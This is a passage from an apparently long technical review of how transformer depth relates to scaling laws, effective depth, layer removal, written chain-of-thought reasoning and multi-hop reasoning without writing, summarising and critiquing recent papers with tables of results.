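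The evidence for averaging is therefore the fitted exponent near 1 and the unrelated directions of successive changes. But the exponent in language models might partly reflect incomplete training, because students with a smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1 early in training. Their exponent rose much more slowly when the teacher strongly favoured a few outputs, as language models often must. Liu and colleagues set this possibility aside because they wanted to explain the loss after training has converged. However, Kaplan and colleagues had found that the most efficient use of computing power is to stop well before convergence, so the possibility could still apply to language models. Liu and colleagues also say that they can't rule out other mechanisms.

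### Linear and nonlinear attention

An earlier paper, *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025), derives a power law in depth from the structure of the data. It analyses transformers with linear attention, which uses the raw attention scores as weights. Each prompt contains example inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule, and the model has to predict the output for a new input. During the forward pass, each layer can improve the model's estimate of the rule by one step of gradient descent.

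Depth isn't always useful for this task. If the inputs vary in the same way in every prompt, training can store that pattern in the weights, and one layer is enough when the prompts are long, but this solution fails if the pattern later changes. If the pattern points in a new random direction in each prompt, the model has to learn a general method, and extra layers help even with unlimited examples. The depth term is then proportional to 1/L^β, where β depends on how the information in the data is divided between strong and weak directions of variation.

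The power law is a sum of many exponentials, one for each direction. In a direction with half the variance of the strongest one, each layer removes about half of the remaining error. In a direction with 1 percent of the strongest one's variance, each layer removes only 1 percent, so halving the error takes 69 layers. The error in strong directions soon becomes negligible, while the error in weak ones keeps falling over many more layers. Every layer reduces the error in every direction, so no direction needs a minimum depth before it starts to improve.

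If this theory applied to language models, an exponent near 1 would be a coincidence of the data. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the data in this way. Peng, Liu and colleagues compared linear attention with ordinary nonlinear attention on two tasks. The easier task was to find the example in the prompt that best matched a query and copy its label, as the second half of an induction head does. The harder task was to average the labels of the two best matches.

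On the easy task, linear attention improved with depth, with exponents from 1.1 to 3.3 depending on the data. Nonlinear attention solved it with a single layer because it could concentrate on the right example. On the harder task, linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers, but nonlinear attention kept improving. The part of its loss that depth could remove fell approximately in inverse proportion to the number of layers for every type of data tested.

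The explanation is that each layer attends to roughly the right examples but divides its attention slightly wrongly, and different layers make different mistakes. In the main version of the model, the output is exactly the average of L separate predictions, one per layer. The loss is therefore

loss = S + (A − S)/L

where A is the average squared error of a single layer's prediction and S is the average product of two different layers' errors, which measures how far they make the same mistakes. If A is 3 and S is 1, the loss is 3 with one layer, 2 with two layers and 1.5 with four, and it can never fall below 1. The formula alone doesn't guarantee inverse depth scaling, because A and S could change with the number of layers. In the experiments, both S and A − S levelled off as the models became deeper.

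This result is weaker evidence for averaging than it seems, because the main model's design rules out composition. Every layer reads the same unchanged examples, so no layer can build on another's results. Peng and colleagues relaxed this and other restrictions one at a time and saw a similar, though only approximate, trend beyond moderate depths. They did not test ordinary text, and they say the mechanism may not operate in full language models. The work is also not independent confirmation, since Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore co-wrote both this paper and the Chinchilla analysis.

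*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) proposes that general mechanisms fix the exponents of current scaling laws, while data and architecture change only the coefficients. Bordelon and colleagues show theoretically that this isn't true of every transformer. Whether the proposal holds for language models depends on how closely their attention resembles the nonlinear case.

### Whether too many layers raise the loss

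In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) claim that beyond a critical depth, adding layers makes the loss worse. They trained 30 transformers with up to about 7 billion parameters and estimated the critical depth as roughly 2.43 × ln(W), where W is the model's width. For a model as wide as GPT-3, that is 23 layers. They attribute the worse loss to the training signal fading on its way back from the output, so that the earliest layers hardly learn.

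Such a limit would have to come from training. A layer adds its output to the existing vector, so a layer that outputs zero changes nothing. A 24-layer model can therefore express everything that a 16-layer model of the same width can. If the deeper model has a higher loss, training has failed to find a solution that exists. Fahim and Karim acknowledge that techniques for stabilising deep models might raise the critical depth.

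Only one series of models in the study tests the claim directly, by adding layers at a fixed width until the loss rises. All of these models have a width of 512:

| Layers | Loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.945 |
| 4 | 3.793 |
| 8 | 3.543 |
| 12 | 3.473 |
| 16 | 3.435 |
| 24 | 3.468 |
| 32 | 3.441 |

The loss rises by 0.033 between 16 and 24 layers, but most of that increase disappears at 32 layers. Each result comes from one run, and all runs used the same seed and peak learning rate. Chance may not explain the whole increase, since Levine and colleagues repeated some of their own runs and found very little variation. The deeper models may also have needed a different learning rate.

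The series is also a rough test of inverse depth scaling, because it varies only depth. If the depth term is proportional to 1/L, each doubling of the layers should lower the loss by half as much as the previous doubling. The loss fell by 0.152, 0.250 and 0.108 with successive doublings, then rose slightly from 16 to 32 layers. Only the change from 0.250 to 0.108 is close to the predicted halving. These results don't support the law, though seven runs with one learning rate can't refute it.

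Among the larger models, the deeper ones were narrower, so comparing them tests which shape is best at a given size. With about a billion parameters, the loss was 2.847 at 12 layers, 2.821 at 24, 2.839 at 48 and 2.978 at 80. Between 12 and 48 layers, the loss varied by less than 1 percent, as Kaplan and colleagues would have expected, and only the most extreme shapes did much worse. With about 7 billion parameters, the loss was 2.298 at 32 layers and 2.417 at 64. The 32-layer model's typical probability for the correct token was therefore about 13 percent higher, which is a substantial difference, but the comparison includes only two models.

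The paper has other problems. It gives the 80-layer model a width of 1,024 in one table and 1,584 in another. It describes the 64-layer model as smaller than the 32-layer model it is compared with in one place and larger in another. The best model with 3 billion parameters had 40 layers, although the paper puts that model's critical depth at 23.

The recommendation that width should grow 2.8 times as fast as depth is no better founded. Its derivation leaves out the penalty for excessive depth. Without that penalty, the loss depends only on the number of parameters and the amount of data, so no shape can be better than another of the same size. The evidence supports the conclusion, which Levine and colleagues had already reached, that a model can be too deep for its size, but it doesn't establish a critical depth of about 20 layers.

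Estimates of the best depth for a given model size still disagree widely. For a model of GPT-3's size, Levine and colleagues' line gives 80 layers, more than three times Fahim and Karim's limit. Inverse depth scaling implies that the best depth grows as the cube root of the number of parameters, but according to Levine and colleagues' line, it grows only with the logarithm of the width. Because of this disagreement, we can't use the best depth to directly measure how many sequential steps text requires.

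### What the curve implies for depth thresholds

If each layer doubled the number of hops a model could follow, and longer chains became rarer as a power law, the loss from chains too long to follow would fall exponentially with depth. The table compares this exponential fall with a loss inversely proportional to depth. Both curves halve between 8 and 16 layers.

| Layers | Depth term left, inverse depth scaling | Depth term left, exponential |
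|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 50% | 50% |
| 32 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 96 | 8.3% | 0.05% |

Liu and colleagues' fit supports the slower curve, but less strongly than the table might suggest, because they assumed a power law from the start and did not compare it with an exponential. They justified the assumption by arguing that an exponential depth term would add logarithmic corrections to the overall scaling law. Such corrections could be hard to detect in the Chinchilla data, where the deepest models have fewer than 50 layers.

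A power law is also compatible with thresholds. Peng and colleagues show mathematically that many exponential declines can add up to a power law if their rates are spread widely enough, as in the linear-attention theory. Sudden drops in loss can add up to inverse depth scaling if tasks become rarer at the right rate as their thresholds rise.

But this version requires a quarter of the depth term that remains at 24 layers to come from predictions that take more than 96 layers. Nobody has identified such predictions in ordinary text, and in theory a model with far fewer layers can follow any lookup chain that would fit in a document. Even if models use one layer per hop, text would have to contain many chains of nearly a hundred hops. Averaging gives an exponent of 1 without any assumption about how often difficult tasks occur, so it is the better explanation of the depth term, though it is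 unproven.

Depth thresholds could explain at most the depth term, one of three terms in the loss that shrink as developers scale up their models. The width and data terms both fall as power laws at any fixed depth. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, attribute the data term to how slowly attention learns to focus on a few tokens, a process that requires no extra layers. The scaling law as a whole is therefore very unlikely to be a sum of depth thresholds.

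Depth thresholds could still matter for abilities that affect too few tokens to show up in the average loss. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) reports that later experiments generally supported Kaplan and colleagues' finding that a model's shape has little effect on pretraining loss, but that depth had an unusually strong effect on the models' performance on other tasks after further training.

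## Whether abilities follow layer count in models of different shapes

Models with a similar loss can still differ in their abilities. If depth thresholds cause emergent abilities, a deep, narrow model should be able to do things that a shallow, wide model of the same size cannot, even when their losses are almost equal.

### Models of equal size

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*. They trained transformers with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters and varied the number of layers within each size. To keep the total constant, they made the small network inside each layer narrower as they added layers. They trained each model on about 131 billion tokens of web text, then trained it further on four tasks that require combining familiar words or structures in new ways.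 In one of them, COGS, the model translates a sentence into a logical formula. "Hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test.

Deeper models generally did better, but most of the benefit came from the first few layers. On COGS, accuracy stopped improving at four to six layers. It levelled off at two to four layers on a version of COGS with simpler formulas and on GeoQuery, where the model turns questions about US geography into database queries. These depths were the same for all three model sizes, although the depth with the lowest loss rose with size, from 5 layers to 12 and then 24. On the fourth task, turning active sentences into passive ones, accuracy didn't level off at a consistent depth.

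A depth threshold predicts roughly that the levelling-off point stays the same as models grow. However, performance levels off at different depths on the two versions of COGS, which cover the same grammar, so the depth partly reflects how the model has to write its answer. Extra layers also didn't help with new sentence structures, such as more deeply nested clauses, where one might most expect them to. Even deep models of the largest size consistently failed on these.

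Petty and colleagues also compared models at points in training when their loss was equal. The deeper ones still generalised better, up to six layers, so lower loss does not fully explain their advantage. But every layer kept a full-sized attention step, so a 24-layer model had 24 times as many attention heads as a one-layer model. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having more heads rather than from using them in sequence. Any real depth thresholds in these results lie at six layers or fewer, while the smallest GPT-3 model has 12.

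Later comparisons use deeper models. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the video platform Bilibili compared models with 9 and 36 layers, both with 1.01 billion parameters. The deeper model did better on benchmarks, and they chose 36 layers for their model Index-1.9B. They present the comparison as a chart without scores, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

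*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) reports full scores for two models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 250 billion tokens. One has 256 layers and a width of 1,024, and the other has 64 layers and a width of 2,048. (The paper counts attention and the feed-forward network as separate layers, so it gives the layer counts as 512 and 128.) The models averaged 52.3 and 52.2 respectively across 14 benchmarks. The deeper model scored higher on six, including the GSM8K maths word problems, and the wider model did better on the other eight.

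The researchers take the GSM8K result as a sign that depth could improve complex reasoning. But they trained the deep model with twice the peak learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights. They also report the deep model's scores at the wide model's learning rate:

| Model | Learning rate | Average of 14 | GSM8K | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 layers, wide | 0.003 | 52.2 | 35.3 | 51.5 | 65.9 |
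| 256 layers, narrow | 0.003 | 49.4 | 31.1 | 48.1 | 64.2 |
| 256 layers, narrow | 0.006 | 52.3 | 38.1 | 52.9 | 64.9 |
| 256 layers, narrow, modified design | 0.006 | 55.5 | 43.8 | 56.3 | 67.4 |

At the same learning rate, the wide model does better on all four measures. Doubling the learning rate raised the deep model's GSM8K score by 7 points, more than twice its final lead of 2.8 points over the wide model. There is no result for the wide model at the higher rate, so we don't know whether it would have gained as much. KEEL, Chen and Wei's modified design in the last row, changes how each layer combines its output with the running vector and adds another 5.7 points on GSM8K with the same number of layers. How well training works evidently matters more here than whether the model has 64 or 256 layers.

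Chen and Wei also trained standard models with 32, 64, 256 and 512 layers, apparently at a fixed width, so the deeper models were also larger. The models scored 9.6, 22.4, 45.6 and 49.8 on GSM8K. The scores rise across the whole range, so the ability doesn't appear at any single depth. Individual problems could still have thresholds, because GSM8K mixes problems of different difficulty.

In other experiments the shallower models won. Fahim and Karim measured only loss, but Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, measured accuracy on puzzles about chains of categories, such as "Every dax is a wug. Every wug is a blicket. Rex is a dax." Their models do not write out reasoning. Instead, they feed their final vector back in as the next input for several steps before answering. The models below all had a width of 768, so this comparison doesn't hold size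 constant:

| Accuracy | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the extra steps | 94.5% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Without them | 13.8% | 16.0% | 53.0% | 34.1% |

With the extra steps, two layers did as well as 12, and making the models wider helped much more than making them deeper. When the models had to answer without those steps, the deeper ones did better, though 12 layers did worse than eight. This fits the idea that depth matters most when a model has only one forward pass. But these models were trained to use the extra steps, so the bottom row doesn't show what models of each depth could have learned to do without them.

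### The GPT-3 and Pythia families

Released models offer another test, because several sizes in a family often have the same number of layers. If abilities follow depth, they should appear when the layer count rises, not when only the width does. The table gives the shapes of the GPT-3 models, from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), and the Pythia models, from *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023).

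| GPT-3 size | Layers | Width | Pythia size | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 12 | 768 | 70M | 6 | 512 |
| 350M | 24 | 1,024 | 160M | 12 | 768 |
| 760M | 24 | 1,536 | 410M | 24 | 1,024 |
| 1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 1B | 16 | 2,048 |
| 2.7B | 32 | 2,560 | 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 |
| 6.7B | 32 | 4,096 | 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 |
| 13B | 40 | 5,140 | 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 |
| 175B | 96 | 12,288 | 12B | 36 | 5,120 |

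GPT-3's two reported jumps in arithmetic accuracy, at 13 and 175 billion parameters, both occur where the number of layers rises, as the proposal predicts. This is weak evidence, because the layer count rises at four of the seven steps between sizes, and two jumps placed at random would both land on such steps 29 percent of the time. Arithmetic accuracy did not jump when the number of layers doubled from 12 to 24. Between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, depth and width both grew by about 25 percent, so the first jump could as easily come from width.

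GPT-3's loss shows no sign of depending on jumps in layer count. Across the eight models, it followed a power law in training compute with only slight deviations, even though three of them have 24 layers and two have 32.

The Pythia family provides a more useful pair, a 1-billion-parameter model with 16 layers and a 410-million-parameter model with 24. Biderman and colleagues tested both after 93,000 training updates, with five worked examples in each prompt, and the larger but shallower model scored higher on six of eight benchmarks. If those six depended mainly on a threshold between 17 and 24 layers, the smaller model should have scored higher on them. The shallower model has 2.7 times as many parameters, excluding the tables that convert between tokens and vectors, and this evidently mattered more than eight extra layers. However, models this small may fail the harder questions for other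 reasons, so the comparison provides little evidence about thresholds that only those questions would reveal.

Another change in Pythia does coincide with an increase in depth. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, the size at which Pythia goes from 24 layers to 32, accuracy came to depend on how often the relevant terms occur in the training data. This dependence was largely absent from smaller models. It appeared only after 65,000 updates, 45 percent of the way through training. The added layers were there from the start, so they may have been necessary for the dependence but cannot explain when it appeared.

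*Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) describes XGLM, a family of multilingual models that would allow a sharper test. Its models with 1.7 and 2.9 billion parameters both have a width of 2,048, but the first has 24 layers and the second has 48. The largest model, with 7.5 billion parameters, has 32 layers. If an ability requires a minimum of 33 to 48 layers, the 2.9-billion-parameter model should have it and the largest model should not. On a graph of scores against model size, the ability would seem to emerge and then disappear.

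Across many families, deeper models score higher. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) analysed 132 base models (models without further training as assistants) from a public leaderboard in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* The number of layers predicted a model's score even after they controlled for its width and the width of the small network in each layer (p < 0.0001). The result held when they grouped the models by family.

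This regression doesn't fully separate depth from size. It adds separate terms for depth and width, but a model's parameter count depends on a product of the two, so the depth term may capture some of the effect of size. It also has no term for the amount of training data. The regression supports the view that depth is useful, but it doesn't show that any particular ability needs a minimum depth.

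### More capable models with fewer layers

The large models in this table show no trend toward more layers, although the most capable models should be getting deeper if layer count were the main limit on what models can do. The table combines figures from model reports and later analyses.

| Model | Year | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 96 | 175B |
| PaLM | 2022 | 118 | 540B |
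| Qwen2.5-32B | 2024 | 64 | 32B |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 80 | 70B |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2025 | 24 | 20.9B |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 36 | 116.8B |

The last two are open-weight models from OpenAI. According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks but uses only a few of them for each token. The larger model therefore uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters per token. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that it nearly matches o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released the same year, on core reasoning benchmarks. The smaller one, with 24 layers, is comparable to the earlier o3-mini. GPT-3 was far less capable, although it has four times as many layers as gpt-oss-20b.

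Unlike GPT-3 in 2020, the gpt-oss models of 2025 were trained partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and they write out a chain of thought before answering. Each token in the chain takes a new forward pass, so the model can spread its work on a hard problem over many passes. The comparison therefore can't show that a 36-layer model could solve the same problems without a chain of thought. It does show that these abilities don't require more than 36 layers in any single pass, so developers didn't need a model deeper than GPT-3 to get them.

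Training data alone can produce a large gain at fixed depth. Li and colleagues trained two versions of their 36-layer model with the same architecture and training schedule. One version saw examples of instructions and answers in the last phase of training, while the other saw only ordinary text. The first averaged 64.9 on six general benchmarks, against 50.6 for the second, and scored 28.2 on GSM8K, against 12.6. Benchmark scores also rose sharply partway through training, while the learning rate was constant, and the researchers could not explain why. Someone who saw only the final scores might easily have mistaken the difference for a new ability that came from greater size or depth.

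The 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models both have 28 layers, according to *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025). Any ability that only the larger model has must therefore come from something other than an added layer.

### What later layers contribute

If many of a model's layers did not measurably contribute to its computation, its layer count would be a poor guide to its abilities. A depth threshold would then have to apply to the model's effective depth, which is the number of layers that do contribute.

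Csordás and colleagues studied this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly with ten problems from GSM8K. They first divided the length of the vector each layer adds by the length of the running vector it adds to. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, fell sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers.

A small addition can still carry important information, so they also measured what happens when the model skips a layer:

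1. They ran the model on a text and recorded what every layer added.
2. They ran it again, but made one layer add nothing.
3. They measured how much this changed the contribution of each later layer.

They recorded the largest change over all positions and texts, so a layer that mattered only occasionally would still stand out. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what many later layers did. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers but still changed the next-token prediction.

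They then skipped a layer only at earlier positions and looked at the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half now made almost no difference, except for a few near the top. The second half therefore seems mainly to adjust the prediction for the current token, without producing intermediate results that later tokens use.

Another method, the logit lens, supports this reading. It applies the model's final output step to the vector an earlier layer produces to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. From about the middle of the model onwards, these early predictions grew steadily more similar to the final one.

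### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model solves multi-step problems by building each step on the last, problems with more steps should make more use of later layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens:

depth score = (1 × e_1 + 2 × e_2 + ... + L × e_L) / (e_1 + e_2 + ... + e_L)

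Here e_l is the effect of skipping layer l. In a four-layer model, the score is 2 if the effects are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and 3 if they are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The researchers compared maths problems across difficulty levels and factual questions across numbers of hops, using 20 examples of each kind. The score did not rise with difficulty or the number of hops.

They also replaced one token's vector at one layer with an uninformative average, to find how deep into the model that token still mattered. In a simple arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of the model. The numbers for later steps did not matter any deeper than the numbers for earlier steps, though they should have if the model worked through the steps in order.

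Hu and colleagues extended this work to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and proposed three measures of effective depth. The first is based on the direction of what each layer adds to the running vector. Layers in the middle of the model tend to cancel part of the vector and later layers tend to strengthen it, so effective depth is the layer where this change occurs. The other two measures use the logit lens. One is the layer where the difference between the early prediction and the final one drops below half its maximum, and the other is the layer where the five most likely tokens first overlap by more than 30 percent with the final five. The table gives the GSM8K results for the instruction-tuned models.

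| Model | Layers | Change of direction | Difference halved | Top five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| 7B | 28 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| 14B | 48 | 32 | 41 | 45 |
| 32B | 64 | 46 | 58 | 60 |

By the first measure, 69 to 75 percent of layers were effective at every model size, so larger models had more of both effective and ineffective layers. The share was not consistently higher for harder tasks. In the largest model, the direction changed at layer 43 for choosing endings to everyday descriptions, layer 46 for GSM8K, and layer 43 for problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest. Models with extra training in long written reasoning had no greater effective depth than the models they came from, so their better reasoning probably comes from writing more rather than from doing more in each forward pass.

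Hu and colleagues conclude that language models underuse their depth, but their other two measures support this less. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the early prediction began to resemble the final one only at layer 58 or 60 of 64. If the layers after the middle did nothing, the resemblance would have appeared much sooner. The measures are also unstable, as the researchers acknowledge. For one small reasoning model, the halving measure gave layer 20 on everyday descriptions, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME.

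There is also some evidence, from a single pair of models, that larger models do the same work as smaller ones in smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues tried to predict the vectors inside the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from those inside the 1.5-billion-parameter one, using a linear formula for each pair of layers. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as the halfway layers of both models. If the deeper model had first repeated all the smaller model's work and then added new stages, its later layers should have been hard to predict.

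### Removing layers

Studies that delete layers from trained models seem to disagree about whether the later layers matter. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on its performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but a larger effect on mathematics. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the results depend heavily on how researchers score the model's answers.

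In one experiment, researchers removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both models on MMLU. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, only the first few layers seemed important. When the models had to write out answers to the same questions, removing middle and later layers also caused large drops in performance.

Which layers mattered also depended on the task. Retrieving the value for a given key relied almost entirely on the first few layers of Llama 3.1 8B, as one would expect of a single lookup. On GSM8K, removing certain middle or late layers of Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, and disabling a single attention head in its final layer could lower it by about 60.

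These losses show that the layers are important for written reasoning, but not that the reasoning requires a long chain of layers. A written solution contains many tokens, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. Suppose that removing a layer makes 1 percent of tokens wrong and that a solution needs 100 correct tokens in a row. Only 37 percent of solutions would survive. Accuracy could therefore fall sharply even if the layer had made only a small correction to each prediction. The final layer's importance can't come from providing an intermediate step for later layers, because there are none.

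Chen and Wei removed single layers from models that included Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, both with 80 layers, and measured how well the models still predicted ordinary web text. The first few layers were essential. Among the rest, removing a later layer did more damage than removing an earlier one. Csordás and colleagues found that later layers have little influence on other layers or on later tokens. The two results are compatible, because a layer with little influence of that kind can still be vital for predicting the next token.

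### What these measurements can't show

A depth score that stays the same for harder problems doesn't prove that all the problems take the same number of sequential steps. Harder problems may have longer written solutions in which no single token is harder to predict. A transformer can also follow several hops in parallel, so a four-hop question may not need many more layers than a two-hop one. And if a model has learned one fixed sequence of steps, long enough for the hardest questions it can answer, it may run the whole sequence on easy questions too.

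The pattern did not hold in Qwen3 32B, a model with a similar design. Its early layers seemed to work largely independently. The model started to combine information from earlier tokens only at around layer 40, and a single layer did much of the combining. Csordás and colleagues conclude that this model uses all its layers, although it too seemed to use the same layers for easy and hard problems.

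Training probably explains much of how a model uses its depth. When the same researchers trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation did use later layers, especially in models that were not also trained to predict the text of the questions. But when they trained Llama 3.2 3B further on the same kind of arithmetic, its use of layers barely changed. If a language model does all its useful computation in the first half of its layers, the reason may therefore be its original training rather than the number of layers the task requires.

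## Written reasoning and repeated layers as substitutes for depth

A depth threshold limits what a model can do in one forward pass. A model that writes out its reasoning runs a new forward pass for every token, and each pass can start from the results of earlier ones. The number of layers then limits how many steps the model can take for each token, but not how many it can take in total.

### A ten-step lookup, with and without writing

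Suppose a text contains ten facts in random order, linking A to B, B to C and so on up to J to K, and the model has to find where the chain from A ends. To answer immediately, it must do all ten lookups in a single pass. Under Tian and colleagues' rules, the last position can cover 1 hop after the second layer, 3 after the third, 7 after the fourth and 15 after the fifth, so five layers are enough. A model that uses one layer for each hop and one to link the pairs, as Muşat's trained models did, needs 11 layers.

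A model that writes down each result needs only two layers. In every pass, an induction head finds the fact that begins with the last token and copies what follows:

| Forward pass | Last token | Fact found | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A to B | B |
| 2 | B | B to C | C |
| 3 | C | C to D | D |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 10 | J | J to K | K |

Within one pass, a transformer can't send a result from its top layer back to its first. If it writes the result as a token, the next pass can read that token at the first layer and continue from there. Ten passes through a two-layer model therefore form a chain of 20 layers.

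Layers and written tokens can replace each other. By the same rules, a chain of 1,000 hops takes 11 layers in a single pass. A five-layer model could in principle follow it in 67 tokens, at 15 hops per token, and a two-layer model in 1,000 tokens.

### Theorems on chain of thought

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that the problems a fixed-depth transformer can solve depend on how many tokens it can write before answering. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can write down the current state after each step, so it can recognise every regular language, including the one that tracks rearrangements of five objects. If it grows as a polynomial in the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

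Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky prove that a one-layer transformer must write at least k tokens to solve the k-hop task, unless its size grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. As in their proof for induction heads, they treat the model as a way for several people, each holding part of the chain, to exchange messages. Each written token corresponds to one round of short messages. With fewer than k rounds, the messages have to be very long.

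Chen, Peng and Wu's theorem about applying L functions in sequence also implies an advantage for written steps, but it applies to real models only when the text is extremely long. Kurtulush (2026) calculated in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that, for a 28-layer Qwen2.5 model, the theorem guarantees failure only if the number of tokens in the prompt has more than 10^34 digits.

### Filler tokens

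Filler tokens are tokens without relevant content, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. They give the model more positions to compute with, but they don't increase the number of steps it can perform in sequence. Every filler position passes through the same layers, and the filler token carries no result back to the first layer. If a model computes an intermediate answer at layer 20, only layers 21 and above can use it, at any position.

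The extra positions do allow more parallel work. A model looking for three numbers in a list that add up to zero can check different combinations at different positions and then pick the one that works. Filler can also help with problems that have several steps. If a step takes three layers at one position but only one when the model spreads the work over many positions, it can fit more steps into the same pass.

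Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, measured this effect in January 2026. A typical question asked for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, with or without filler that counted from 1 to 300:

| Model | 2 hops, no filler | 2 hops, filler | 3 hops, no filler | 3 hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
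| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler did. Neither change adds layers, so the models without filler can't have failed only because they had too few layers.

### How many steps models manage without writing

Greenblatt's questions use facts that models already know. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions and 3.9 percent of the three-hop ones, so Gemini 3 Pro's results are a large improvement. However, users can't turn off its reasoning, and Greenblatt's workaround may have missed some hidden reasoning. With four hops, every model was at or near chance.

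The limit was much less strict when the model didn't have to recall the facts. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a complete lookup table for each hop and repeated the problem and the tables. The model then made no mistakes at two and three hops and got more than 75 percent right at four. It evidently has enough layers for four lookups, so the difficulty with four hops comes at least partly from recall.

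One likely reason is that a transformer stores facts in particular layers. A fact stored only in early layers can't be used for the second hop, because the answer to the first hop isn't available until later layers. Written reasoning removes this problem, since every pass begins again at the first layer. The storage of facts in particular layers could also explain an earlier result. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports that models taught invented facts, including GPT-4o, could not combine two of them without written reasoning, but could sometimes combine one with a fact they already knew.

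Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used a planning task that involves no recall. The model is given a network with several paths of equal length leading out from a central point, and the endpoint of one path. It must name the first point on that path, which it can find only by tracing a path to its end. They counted a model as able to plan a given number of steps if it did detectably better than chance.

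| Model | Steps without writing |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained on the task | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained further on the task | 5 |
| GPT-4o, trained further on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, shown examples in the prompt | 7 |

When the researchers trained models to write out the path, they handled 20 steps, the most anyone tested, after only 20 training updates.

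The ceiling probably doesn't come from having too few layers, despite the paper's title. Adding layers to the small transformer did not get it past three steps, but changing the training method did. The researchers first taught it to write out the steps and then gradually removed them, after which it planned six steps perfectly on networks with two paths. Models trained on five steps also solved problems of up to eight steps in tests, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight never beat chance. Xu and colleagues trained each model on problems of a single length, so each faced the same difficulty as Muşat's models without intermediate targets. They cite earlier work in which small transformers reached at least 15 steps by training on short and long problems together.

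Kurtulush compared immediate answers with answers given after written reasoning on standard benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of maths problems and on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge.

| Model | Layers | GSM8K, immediate | GSM8K, written | MATH, immediate | MATH, written | MMLU, immediate | MMLU, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 23.1 | 91.1 | 16.8 | 84.3 | 74.1 | 78.7 |
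| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13.8 | 73.6 | 4.7 | 63.3 | 68.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 39.9 | 93.8 | 31.9 | 87.3 | 82.0 | 84.4 |

On GSM8K, writing out its reasoning raised the 28-layer model's score by 68 points. Without written reasoning, the 64-layer model scored only 17 points higher than the 28-layer model, despite having over four times as many parameters. Written reasoning hardly mattered on MMLU, where most questions require a fact rather than a calculation. Immediate answers became less accurate as problems required more steps, while answers that followed written reasoning stayed about equally accurate.

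A limit of a few steps per pass would produce this pattern. But the number of layers doesn't predict the scores well, since the 32-layer model did worse than the 28-layer one on every immediate test. The immediate answers could also take more than one pass, because models were allowed up to 32 tokens on GSM8K and 64 on MATH, which may have left room for a little written work.

### Models that reuse their layers

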